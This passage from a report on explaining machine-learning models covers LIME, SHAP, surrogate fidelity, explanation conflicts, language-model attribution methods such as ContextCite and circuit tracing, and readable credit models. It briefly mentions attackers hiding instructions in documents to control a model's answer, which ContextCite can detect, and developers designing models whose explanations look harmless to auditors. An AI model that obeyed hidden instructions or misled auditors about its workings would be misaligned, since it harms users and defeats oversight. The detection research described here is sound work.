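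Tree ensembles consist entirely of such steps. As Günther and colleagues point out, the slope of a decision tree is zero at almost every input, so learning that it is zero only rules out a split at that exact point. *s-LIME* (2022) proposes a variant of LIME that has the same difficulty with random forests. In a narrow enough neighbourhood its coefficients are all zero, which is correct but useless. The paper suggests using a wider neighbourhood or a surrogate made of rules. A wider neighbourhood brings back the arbitrary slopes in the table. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) also notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing LIME's width when the true structure is unknown.

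LIME can also miss the effect of a step. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands, which turned a model's output into a step function of age. When this changed a person's predicted probability, the SHAP value for age tended to move with it (correlation 0.42 to 0.76), but LIME's coefficient barely did (about 0.10). The surrogate's constant term may absorb changes in the level of the output, or the cause may be sampling noise, since LIME's explanations of the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The experiment could not distinguish between these causes, but in either case a steady LIME coefficient is poor evidence that the steps make no difference.

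Reporting where the score jumps is more useful. The score is 1 at a debt of 0.1 and 0 at a debt of −0.9, so the analyst can query the midpoint and keep whichever half contains the change. Ten queries narrow the location to within 0.001. The analyst can then tell the applicant that the score drops once debt falls below 0, which a slope would not show. This search finds only one jump, so the analyst should first query evenly spaced values in case there are several. The threshold may also depend on other factors, in which case the result applies only to this applicant.

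### Changed populations

A surrogate can stop matching the complex model even if nobody changes either of them. Suppose all of a lender's applicants last year had above-average income volatility, spread evenly from v = 0 to v = 1. The slope on debt in the two-factor score is 1 + 2v, which averages 2 for these applicants. The best linear surrogate is 2d, and it fits closely, with an R² of 0.92.

This year the lender starts advertising to people with steady jobs, and the new applicants' volatility runs from −1 to 0. The slope on debt averages zero for them, and the old surrogate has an R² of −12, meaning its squared error is 13 times that of predicting the average score for everybody. Refitting a linear surrogate to the new applicants only raises R² to 0, because debt raises the score for half of them and lowers it for the other half. The analyst needs a different form of surrogate, such as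 one with a product term.

Eshbaugh found a milder case in the house-price network trained on the middle 80% of incomes. The linear surrogate's R² fell from about 0.65 in that group to 0.29 among homes in the lowest-income tenth. An analyst can treat such a drop in fidelity as a warning that an explanation no longer applies. But steady fidelity does not mean that the model still predicts well, as the high-income homes showed.

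An analyst can also design surrogates to keep matching the model when the input data change. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) trained a five-layer network on artificial data, then altered the correlations, averages and spread of the inputs. When the correlations changed, the surrogates designed this way lost less than 10% of their fidelity, while those from LIME, SHAP and an earlier method called MUSE lost more. But the network had learned from randomly assigned labels, so there was no real pattern to find, and the result may not carry over to a credit model.

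The simplest remedy is to measure fidelity again on each month's applicants, segment by segment. This requires only both models' outputs, not repayment records, so a lender can notice the problem within weeks instead of waiting a year for defaults. The estimate for a segment will be rough until it has enough new applicants.

### When two explanations conflict

Analysts often check one explanation method with a second, and must then decide what to do if the two disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which factors ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought it made no sense to compare the numbers themselves, because a LIME coefficient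 and a Shapley value measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The applicant with debt of 0.5 and volatility of −0.8 shows why one measure is not enough. For this applicant, the two-factor score's gradient is −0.6 for debt and 1.0 for volatility, while KernelSHAP gives 0.1 and −0.4. The last column ranks factors by size, ignoring the sign.

| Measure | What it calculates | Gradient against KernelSHAP |
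|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the leading factors that appear in both explanations | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of a chosen set of factors | 1 |
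| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen factors in the same order | 1 |

Four measures give perfect agreement, although the signs are opposite for both factors.

The main experiment compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets: COMPAS records for 4,937 defendants, 1,000 German loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the factors that the other ranked high. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on the loan data, which have 20 factors instead of seven. Methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the leading words.

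Agreement between methods was mixed on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions of a picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement may depend heavily on the size of the units being ranked, though the two comparisons also used different methods.

In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. When they saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and Gradient times Input 7% of the time. They often chose a method because it had better theory, was more recent, gave an answer that matched their intuition, or is normally used for tables of data. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied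 on personal rules of thumb to resolve the conflicts, five had no clear way to do so, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. The groups were small and recruited through mailing lists on explainable machine learning, but if specialists choose this way, others are unlikely to do better.

Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is especially risky. An analyst usually runs these methods to find out whether the model does something unexpected, such as lowering the score as debt rises, and an analyst who chooses by intuition would discard the explanation that reveals it.

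Much of the disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. The pairs that agreed best on the COMPAS data were the gradient with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input with Integrated Gradients, as the earlier analysis by Han's group would predict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a conflict is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same way of perturbing inputs and the same rule for filling in missing factors. Its protocol is to check first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same factors, and then to compare how they treat missing factors. If the methods differ at this stage, their results don't conflict, and the analyst only has to decide which quantity answers the question.

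*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a later study of credit data, found that the choice of explanation method can matter more than the choice of model. Five different models shared 86% of their ten most important factors on average, and their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.78. The explanation methods SHAP and LIME shared 80% of the top ten, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.43, meaning they ordered about seven in ten pairs of factors the same way. LIME's most important factor, owning a home outright, was eleventh in the SHAP ranking. In this case, a report could fairly safely have listed the main factors without ranking them, but not named the single most important one.

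*XALIGN* (2026) treats conflicts as a guide to where an analyst should look more closely, and agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. On the German loan data, its three methods gave similar patterns for the length of the loan, its amount and the state of the applicant's current account. Relying on such agreement is reasonable if the methods can fail independently, but they often share assumptions. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both give debt +0.1 for the applicant in the two-factor example, but an analyst who took this as proof that more debt raises the score would be wrong.

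### What the impossibility theorem proves

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues explains why this mistake is hard to avoid. It applies to methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients that are *complete* (the contributions they assign to the factors add up to the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline such as the average) and *linear* (they treat each factor separately when the model has no interactions).

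The theorem also makes two assumptions. The complex model must come from a class that can behave one way near the applicant and another way farther away, as a neural network of modest size can. The baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood the question is about, so that changes in the model's behaviour far from the applicant can affect the average.

Two invented scores, each with debt d as its only input, show how the argument works. The first score is d, and the second is 1 + 3d when debt is below 0 and 1 − d otherwise. If debt is spread evenly from −1 to 1, both scores average 0, and both give an applicant with a debt of 0.5 a score of 0.5. A complete method must therefore assign debt a contribution of 0.5 in both cases. Yet a little more debt raises the first score and lowers the second. The second score averages 0 because its low values at low debt, where it rises steeply,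 offset its higher values elsewhere, and this can't be seen from the contribution.

An analyst might use the contribution to test whether more debt raises the score. The test's sensitivity is its success rate on rising scores, and its specificity is its success rate on falling scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for the least favourable models in the class, the two rates cannot add up to more than 1. A coin toss does as well, since a coin that comes up "rising" 70% of the time correctly identifies 70% of rising scores and 30% of falling ones. Taking more samples or computing the contributions more precisely doesn't help, because the two scores have the same contributions.

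Some explanations are still useful. The contribution of 0.5 correctly measures how far the applicant's debt moves the score from the average. Someone who knows that the model is linear can also rule out the second score immediately. The theorem covers only complete methods. In tests on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found tasks on which plain gradients and LIME did better than the complete methods.

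Günther and colleagues extended this concern to those other methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone left possible. Gradients fail this test if the model could be any differentiable function, because a small change to the function near the applicant can produce any slope there without affecting anyone else's prediction. SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help.

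The same explanations become informative if the reader also knows that the model is simple enough. In the two-factor example, the slope on debt is −0.6 at v = −0.8, and slopes in this score change by at most 2 per unit of distance. A reader can conclude from both facts, but not from the slope alone, that more debt lowers the score for everyone within 0.3 of this applicant.

For tree models, the helpful fact is a limit on depth, but this limit may be too loose to use in practice. A single tree of depth K has at most 2^K different outputs, and the proof requires more sample points than that. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, could be equivalent to one tree 3,000 questions deep, which would require more than 2^3000 sample points, far more than anyone will ever have.

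The standard is also strict, because only what a reader can exclude with certainty counts. Günther and colleagues leave to future work conclusions that are very probable but not certain, and they accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding errors in code. Their argument is stronger when a lender gives one explanation to an applicant who will act on it and who knows nothing about how smooth the model is.

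### Putting an exact question to the model

An analyst can avoid these problems by querying the complex model directly with an exact question, such as "Would 0.1 more debt raise the score of most applicants like this one?" "Is debt important?" is too vague to test. The analyst draws real or plausible applicants from a stated neighbourhood, runs the model on each with and without the extra debt, and counts how often the score rises. In the two-factor example, it rises for three-quarters of all applicants but for none of those within 0.2 of the applicant in question.

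Querying the model directly requires no surrogate, so surrogate fidelity is not an issue. The remaining error comes from sampling and shrinks with more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues derived how many queries are enough for a given accuracy, and one of their examples needs roughly 20,000. A lender's own staff can usually run that many on a credit model easily, but an outsider who pays for each query or faces a daily limit may not be able to.

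The drawback is that each set of queries answers only one question, so surrogates and Shapley values are still useful for deciding which questions to ask first. But research cited by Günther and colleagues shows that a developer can design a model to make its explanations look harmless, so an outside auditor should not rely on the lender's explanations alone to choose the questions.

The analyst also has to specify what happens to the other factors when one changes. In the card example, changing the balance while holding the interest fixed shows which input the model uses. But a customer who pays off part of the balance will also pay less interest next month, so the analyst has to change both inputs to predict that customer's new score. For a model that used both, the result could be quite different from changing the balance alone.

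## Applying the method to language models

A credit model takes a table with a column for each factor, but a language model takes text. It is a neural network that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The tokens of a loan application mean little on their own, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a factor before fitting a surrogate. A factor can be a fact about the case, a passage of the text, or a feature inside the network.

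### Facts about a described case

When a language model judges many cases written in the same format, an analyst can vary the facts, collect the model's decisions and fit a regression to them. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) does this for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model used on Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers.

The team made 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining every value of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education and first name. They also wrote 16 project descriptions, which all required five years' experience and offered €400 a day but differed in details such as the size of the firm. Gemini rated the chance of hiring for each of the 172,800 profile-project pairs three times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the regression used the average. Because the profiles cover every combination,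 the attributes don't correlate as they would in real applications, so the regression can separate their effects.

Each coefficient shows how far one change moves the score of a reference candidate, a man with a European name and a master's degree who matches the project perfectly.

| Change from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
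| Distantly related skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Asking for more or less than €400 a day also lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Gemini's written reasons described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience, even though each profile stated the candidate's experience.

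The regression had an R² of 0.90, and a random forest with the same inputs reached 0.93, so Gemini's scores in this task are close to a weighted sum of those inputs. Repeated runs gave the same score for more than 97% of pairs, so hardly any of the unexplained 10% of the variance is due to chance. It probably comes from interactions between the inputs, or from details of the projects that the regression left out. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the regression's typical error is √0.10 × 1.3, or about 0.4 points.

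Some of the interactions involved names. An Arabic name lowered a perfectly matched candidate's score by 0.026 points, but reduced the penalty for too little experience by 0.071. An inexperienced candidate with an Arabic name therefore scored slightly higher than an otherwise identical one with a European man's name. But having no reputation lowered the score of the candidate with the Arabic name by an extra 0.068 points. These effects nearly cancel on average, much as the effect of volatility does in the two-factor score. They are small, but could determine which of two otherwise equal candidates ranks higher.

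The coefficients also depend on the question, so a lender that changes its prompt should repeat the regression. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank three candidates instead of scoring them one by one, skills became by far the most important factor, and names and education also mattered more. In a second test, with writers instead of developers, women's names lowered the score on average.

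Scoring every pair three times took more than half a million queries, but a random sample can be much smaller. With a typical error of 0.4 points, about 1,000 random pairs would be enough to estimate the average effect of a two-valued attribute to within 0.05 points. Estimating an interaction between two such attributes to within 0.02 points would take about 26,000 pairs. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) presents GPT models with 10,000 randomly sampled immigration cases that vary in nine attributes, including country of origin, profession and language skill.

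These regressions are surrogates, so they don't show whether the decisions are good. Hoffmann and colleagues propose giving the same profiles to human recruiters and fitting the same regression to their ratings. Comparing the two sets of coefficients would show where Gemini and the recruiters weigh candidates differently, though the recruiters could be biased too.

### Passages that led to an answer

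Attributes are less useful when a language model answers a question about one long document. The analyst can instead treat each sentence of the document as a factor and see how removing some of them affects the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step method for doing this.

1. Save the model's answer to the question, and split the document into sentences.
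2. Delete a random set of sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
3. Give the model the shortened document and calculate the probability that it would write the original answer word for word. Convert this probability to log-odds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 32 times, then use the lasso to fit

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's contribution to the answer. ContextCite works much like LIME on text, except that it deletes sentences instead of words and counts every shortened document equally. It needs token probabilities, which some companies do not provide for their models.

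The lasso needs few queries because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a 98-sentence document about Antarctica in which two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the sentences with the largest weights and measured how much the answer's probability fell. They also checked whether the weights predicted the effect of new random deletions. With only 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat deleting one sentence at a time, as well as methods based on gradients or similarity of meaning. Ranking sentences by the language model's attention weights worked almost as well on Llama but poorly on Phi-3.

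A sentence can lead a model to an answer without supporting that answer. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, while ContextCite should find the misread sentence. ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document to control the answer. In tests of two kinds of attack, the hidden instruction had the largest weight more than 95% of the time.

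Running the deletions on a smaller language model takes less computation, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller stand-ins gave less faithful results.

### Words and sentences that work together

A weight for each sentence can mislead when two sentences contain the same fact. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 90% if it sees either sentence or both, and 10% if it sees neither. Deleting one sentence at a time changes nothing, so that test wrongly suggests that neither sentence matters. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations gives both sentences the same large weight, but its predictions are wrong:

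| Sentences present | Actual probability | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 96% |
| Only one | 90% | 75% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% |

An interaction term corrects this. If x is +1 for a sentence that is present and −1 for one that is missing, the log-odds are exactly

1.1 × (1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits surrogates made of products like x₁x₂, and each product can involve more than two words or sentences. It gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, whereas SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

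The difficulty is the number of possible groups, since a text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter, and uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which parts of the text to delete. The pattern of changes in the output then shows which group is responsible. This still takes 31,488 queries for a text with 93 to 215 parts and 43,008 for one with about a thousand or more.

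Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 new random deletions per text. These are some of their results:

| Task | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Reading comprehension, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reading comprehension, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

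SHAP's scores look very poor because its values have to add up to the output for the full text but don't have to predict the output after random deletions. SPEX's advantage over LIME ranges from large to slight.

Simpler approaches can be better for short texts. On questions with 16 to 31 sentences, a method that fits every group of up to three sentences had an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. A document of ten sentences has only 1,024 possible shortened versions, so the analyst can query them all.

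In another example, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong answer to a changed version of the trolley problem 92.1% of the time. In the usual puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In the changed version, the trolley is heading away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP attributed more of the error to the two appearances of "trolley" than to any other words. SPEX found that the combination of both appearances with "pulling" and "lever" contributed to the error, which suggests that the model was responding to the usual puzzle.

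Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words matters, the smaller groups within it usually matter too. Their method deletes random parts of the text, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the most important groups from them. For a text with 100 parts, their largest budget is about 5,300 queries. The resulting surrogates were on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than linear ones.

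ProxySPEX does worse when a group matters but the smaller groups within it do not. The disagreement 2dv in the two-factor example has this form, and greedy trees did poorly on it for the same reason. The surrogate can also be hard to read, since it may need about 200 terms to match the full ensemble's fidelity. It makes sense to start with a linear surrogate and add interactions only if the linear one predicts the effects of new deletions badly.

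### Features inside the network

Deleting text can show which words matter, but not what the network does with them. To study that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built surrogates for parts of the network (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

A typical language model has many layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each token. The Anthropic team trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which uses millions of units called features, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. Training penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time, and people can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*.

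The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original model for 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts for which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a local version of the replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale its activations, and hold these fixed in the local version. They then add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that, with these corrections, the local version can match the original's activations exactly on that prompt.

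The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. In the two-factor example, the applicant with debt d = 0.5 and volatility v = −0.8 has a true score of −0.3, but the surrogate g = d gives 0.5. Adding an error term of −0.8 makes the surrogate exactly right for this applicant. But if debt rises to 0.6 and the error term stays fixed, the corrected surrogate rises to −0.2 while the true score falls to −0.36.

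The local version produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how active features contribute to one another and to the answer. For a prompt whose answer is "Austin", the graph shows a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answers. Researchers can test this in the original model. If they suppress the Texas feature and activate a California feature instead, the answer changes to "Sacramento".

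Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature on the later one. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local version and in the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they differed more in later layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often but made worse errors in the size of the effects.

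Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can also leave out the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs cannot show which mechanism the original model uses, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The Texas test is stronger evidence because it measures the effect on the original model's answer. It supports a role for the Texas feature, but not every connection in the graph.

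*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible improvement called Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to match the original's slopes as well as its outputs. In the two-factor example, this would penalise the corrected surrogate for having a slope of 1 on debt when the true slope is −0.6.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, in a project described by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Other evaluations report higher scores on small open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in what they replaced. The graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence on the answer could be traced through features back to the prompt rather than to an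 error term. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. That test used the study's own prompts and a different kind of transcoder, so the result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 50%. Neither the replacement score nor the rate of matching tokens measures whether the replacement responds to interventions as the original does.

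### Simplified copies on new kinds of input

A simplified copy of a model can match the original on familiar text and then fail on unfamiliar text. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small language models trained to close brackets. In a string such as "([", the model has to predict "]" before ")". The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

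The network decides which earlier bracket to look at by comparing lists of numbers that represent the brackets. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to as few as four dimensions. The compressed copy made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original's predictions were still almost perfect, but the copy's often differed from them.

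A different simplification, which made the network attend only to the earlier bracket with the highest attention score, erred in the opposite direction. This copy matched the original well on new arrangements, but did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. An analyst who studied only the copy would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

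The team found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained on Java, a programming language. Simplifying one attention head, a component that helped the model repeat earlier words, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so the gap does not appear with every new kind of input.

The researchers suggest that compression keeps the features that vary most in familiar data and loses weaker ones that matter in other data. In the bracket task, the copy seemed to preserve whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lose finer distinctions. The models were small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the gap in a large model is unknown.

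Transcoders could have the same problem, because they also learn from a sample of text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters that asked for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words in the graph for that prompt were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused. They could at least tell from the large share of error terms that the explanation was incomplete.

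### Which validity conditions carry over

The five conditions for a local approximation also apply to text, but some need different tests.

A surrogate fitted to versions of a document with sentences randomly deleted should still match the model on the full document, but random deletions do not test this. If each of 98 sentences has an even chance of staying, a shortened version almost always keeps only 34 to 64 of them. The analyst should therefore also compare the two models on the full document and on versions missing only one or two sentences. A local replacement model automatically matches the original model on the prompt, so the analyst has to test it with interventions on the original model instead.

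The surrogate should still predict the model's outputs better than a constant does on fresh inputs. For text, some of these inputs should be of a new kind, such as a different document type or language, because Friedman's copies would have passed a test that used only familiar kinds of input.

Checking that inputs are possible and plausible requires a new test for text, because no simple rule identifies an impossible text the way a lender's rule can identify a negative balance. Replacing half the words with a placeholder produces text unlike any normal document, and deleting a sentence may leave a later "it" referring to nothing. Changing a fact within a complete profile, as in the Malt study, keeps the text natural, though the combination of facts may still be odd. Someone should read a sample of the altered texts before relying on the results.

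The leading factors should still be the same when the analyst resamples the data, rewords the prompt or, for passages, divides the text differently. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the analyst needs to repeat each query often enough to separate that variation from a factor's effect.

The error also has to be smaller than the margin that determines the decision. This is easy to check for a score or a yes-or-no answer. With free text, the probability of the original wording can fall just because the model would now phrase the same answer differently. Before concluding that a passage changed the answer, the analyst should delete the passage, have the model write a new answer, and compare the meaning of the two answers.

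## Deciding whether to keep the complex model

A lender that has compared the two models and tested its explanations still has to choose which model to use for decisions. It can keep the complex model and explain it, use a readable model instead, or use each for some cases. The choice depends largely on how much accuracy the complex model adds and who is entitled to an explanation.

### Rudin's case for readable models

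Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes the best-known argument against keeping the complex model. If an explanation matched the complex model for every input, a lender could use the explanation as its model and discard the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. A surrogate that reproduces 90% of a lender's decisions is wrong about one applicant in ten, and those applicants can't tell.

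Rudin also argues that for tables of meaningful factors, such as credit records, a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate as a complex one. Her main example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score. Readability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can spot and correct errors in its data. The Rashomon effect gives her argument some further support, because if many models are equally good, one of them may well be simple.

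Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a complex model if a readable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone introducing a complex model to report how accurate readable alternatives are, which amounts to running a benchmark.

The point about fidelity holds for surrogates but not for direct queries, which use the complex model itself. However, no single query provides a short general account of a decision, such as its main reasons, which is a problem when someone needs one.

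### Objections to the argument

One objection is that complex models are sometimes more accurate, and that this accuracy has social value. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, accepts that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, but says that banning hard-to-explain models could stop banks from managing risk better. BaFin likewise described opacity as a drawback of better-performing models that their higher predictive ability can justify.

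This is consistent with Rudin's rule, which applies only when a readable model does equally well. The disagreement is about how often that happens. A lender can test this on its own loans by building a good readable model and comparing its performance with the complex model's.

A second objection is that readability is a matter of degree. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), written with a group of US banks, points out that models sold as "inherently interpretable" can still contain complex mathematics that needs careful testing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. By that standard, a logistic regression with 20 coefficients is too long, and an explainable boosting machine with 50 curves is far too long. People can still check those curves one at a time, but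 they can't do that with the trees in a large ensemble.

Readable models can also be misleading. FinRegLab describes a dataset with four similar measures of an applicant's highest credit limit. The measures differ in the type of account they cover and in whether they include accounts where the applicant is only an authorised user. A modeller might put two of them into a logistic regression without knowing what risk each one captures, or when one of the omitted measures would predict better. The documentation usually covers the chosen inputs well, but not the rejected ones.

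The linear benchmark for the two-factor score, g = d, is a clearer example. Anyone can read it, but if the two-factor score is right, a reader would wrongly conclude that income volatility has no bearing on risk. So a lender has to test even a readable model. Its mistakes are easier to find, though, because an expert who knows that volatility matters can see that the formula leaves it out.

### What an accuracy gap is worth

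The accuracy gap between two models is usually reported as a difference in ranking score, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The value of a small gap, such as two points, depends on the size of the loan book.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans and 5% of them would default. A readable model has a ranking score of 0.75, and a complex model has a score of 0.77. Suppose also that each model's outputs follow bell curves of equal width for defaulters and non-defaulters. The lender can then use the extra accuracy in either of two ways.

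| | Readable model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults if the lender approves 80,000 people | 2,399 | 2,232 |
| Approvals if the lender accepts a default rate of 3% | about 80,000 | about 83,500 |

The complex model avoids 167 defaults, or 7% of the total, if the lender keeps the number of approvals fixed, and allows about 3,500 more people to borrow if the lender keeps the default rate fixed instead. If a default costs $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $300, the first option is worth about $885,000 and the second about $490,000. A lender with 5,000 applicants would gain at most about $44,000, which might not pay for the extra staff needed to test and explain the complex model.

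The right comparison is with the best readable model, which may not be the one the lender uses now. If an explainable boosting machine scored 0.765 on the same loans, the complex model would avoid only about 40 more defaults than the boosting machine. In the telecom test by Nori and colleagues, XGBoost did better than logistic regression but had no advantage over an explainable boosting machine.

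Small gaps are also hard to measure. With 10,000 test loans and 500 defaults, a ranking score of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.025. Testing both models on the same loans gives a more precise estimate of the difference, but a gap of 0.02 could still be mostly chance. The lender should also repeat the comparison on loans from a later period, since a complex model may lose more of its accuracy when conditions change.

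### Moving the complex model's discoveries into a readable one

A lender can use the complex model to build a better readable model and then retire the complex one. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (September 2025) tests this approach on Lending Club loans. It trains XGBoost, uses SHAP values to pick the most important inputs, and trains two readable models on those inputs alone. One is an explainable boosting machine, and the other is a logistic regression that takes some of its inputs from small decision trees. With only 10 inputs, 88.5% fewer than the full XGBoost model used, both were about as accurate as that model.

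The two-factor score shows why selecting inputs with SHAP can help. An analyst who chose inputs by their coefficients in a linear regression would drop volatility, because its coefficient is zero. Using SHAP, the analyst would keep it, because its mean absolute Shapley value is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for debt. An explainable boosting machine with a pair term could then reproduce the score exactly.

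The result comes from one set of loans that a lender had already approved, so it doesn't show how the readable models would rank refused applicants. SHAP can split credit among near-duplicate inputs, so a strict limit of 10 inputs might exclude all of the near-duplicates unless the analyst groups them first.

Another approach is to keep the complex model but restrict what it can learn. FinRegLab reports that most lenders combine such restrictions with explanation tools. Lenders may limit the depth of the trees or the number of inputs that can interact, or require the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a given input increases.

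If the lender requires that more debt never lower the two-factor score, the closest allowed model gives (1 + 2v)d to applicants with volatility of at least −0.5 and 0 to everyone else. Its average squared error is 0.028, compared with 0.44 for the linear benchmark, and it explains 96% of the variance in the original score. The error is small overall, but it comes entirely from the quarter of applicants with the most stable incomes, whose scores no longer depend on their debt.

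### Dividing cases between the models

If neither model is good enough for everyone, the lender can use a hybrid, with the readable model for some cases and the complex model for the rest. How well this works depends on the rule for assigning cases to each model.

One rule is to use the readable model to decide the clear cases. Many lenders do something similar with a single score. In an example from FinRegLab, a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 700, refuses everyone below 600 and examines the rest more closely. This saves work, but it assumes that the score is right in the clear cases.

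That assumption fails for the two-factor example. Suppose again that the two-factor score is exactly right and that the lender should refuse everyone who scores above 0. The linear benchmark, which uses only debt, makes the wrong decision for everyone whose volatility is below −0.5.

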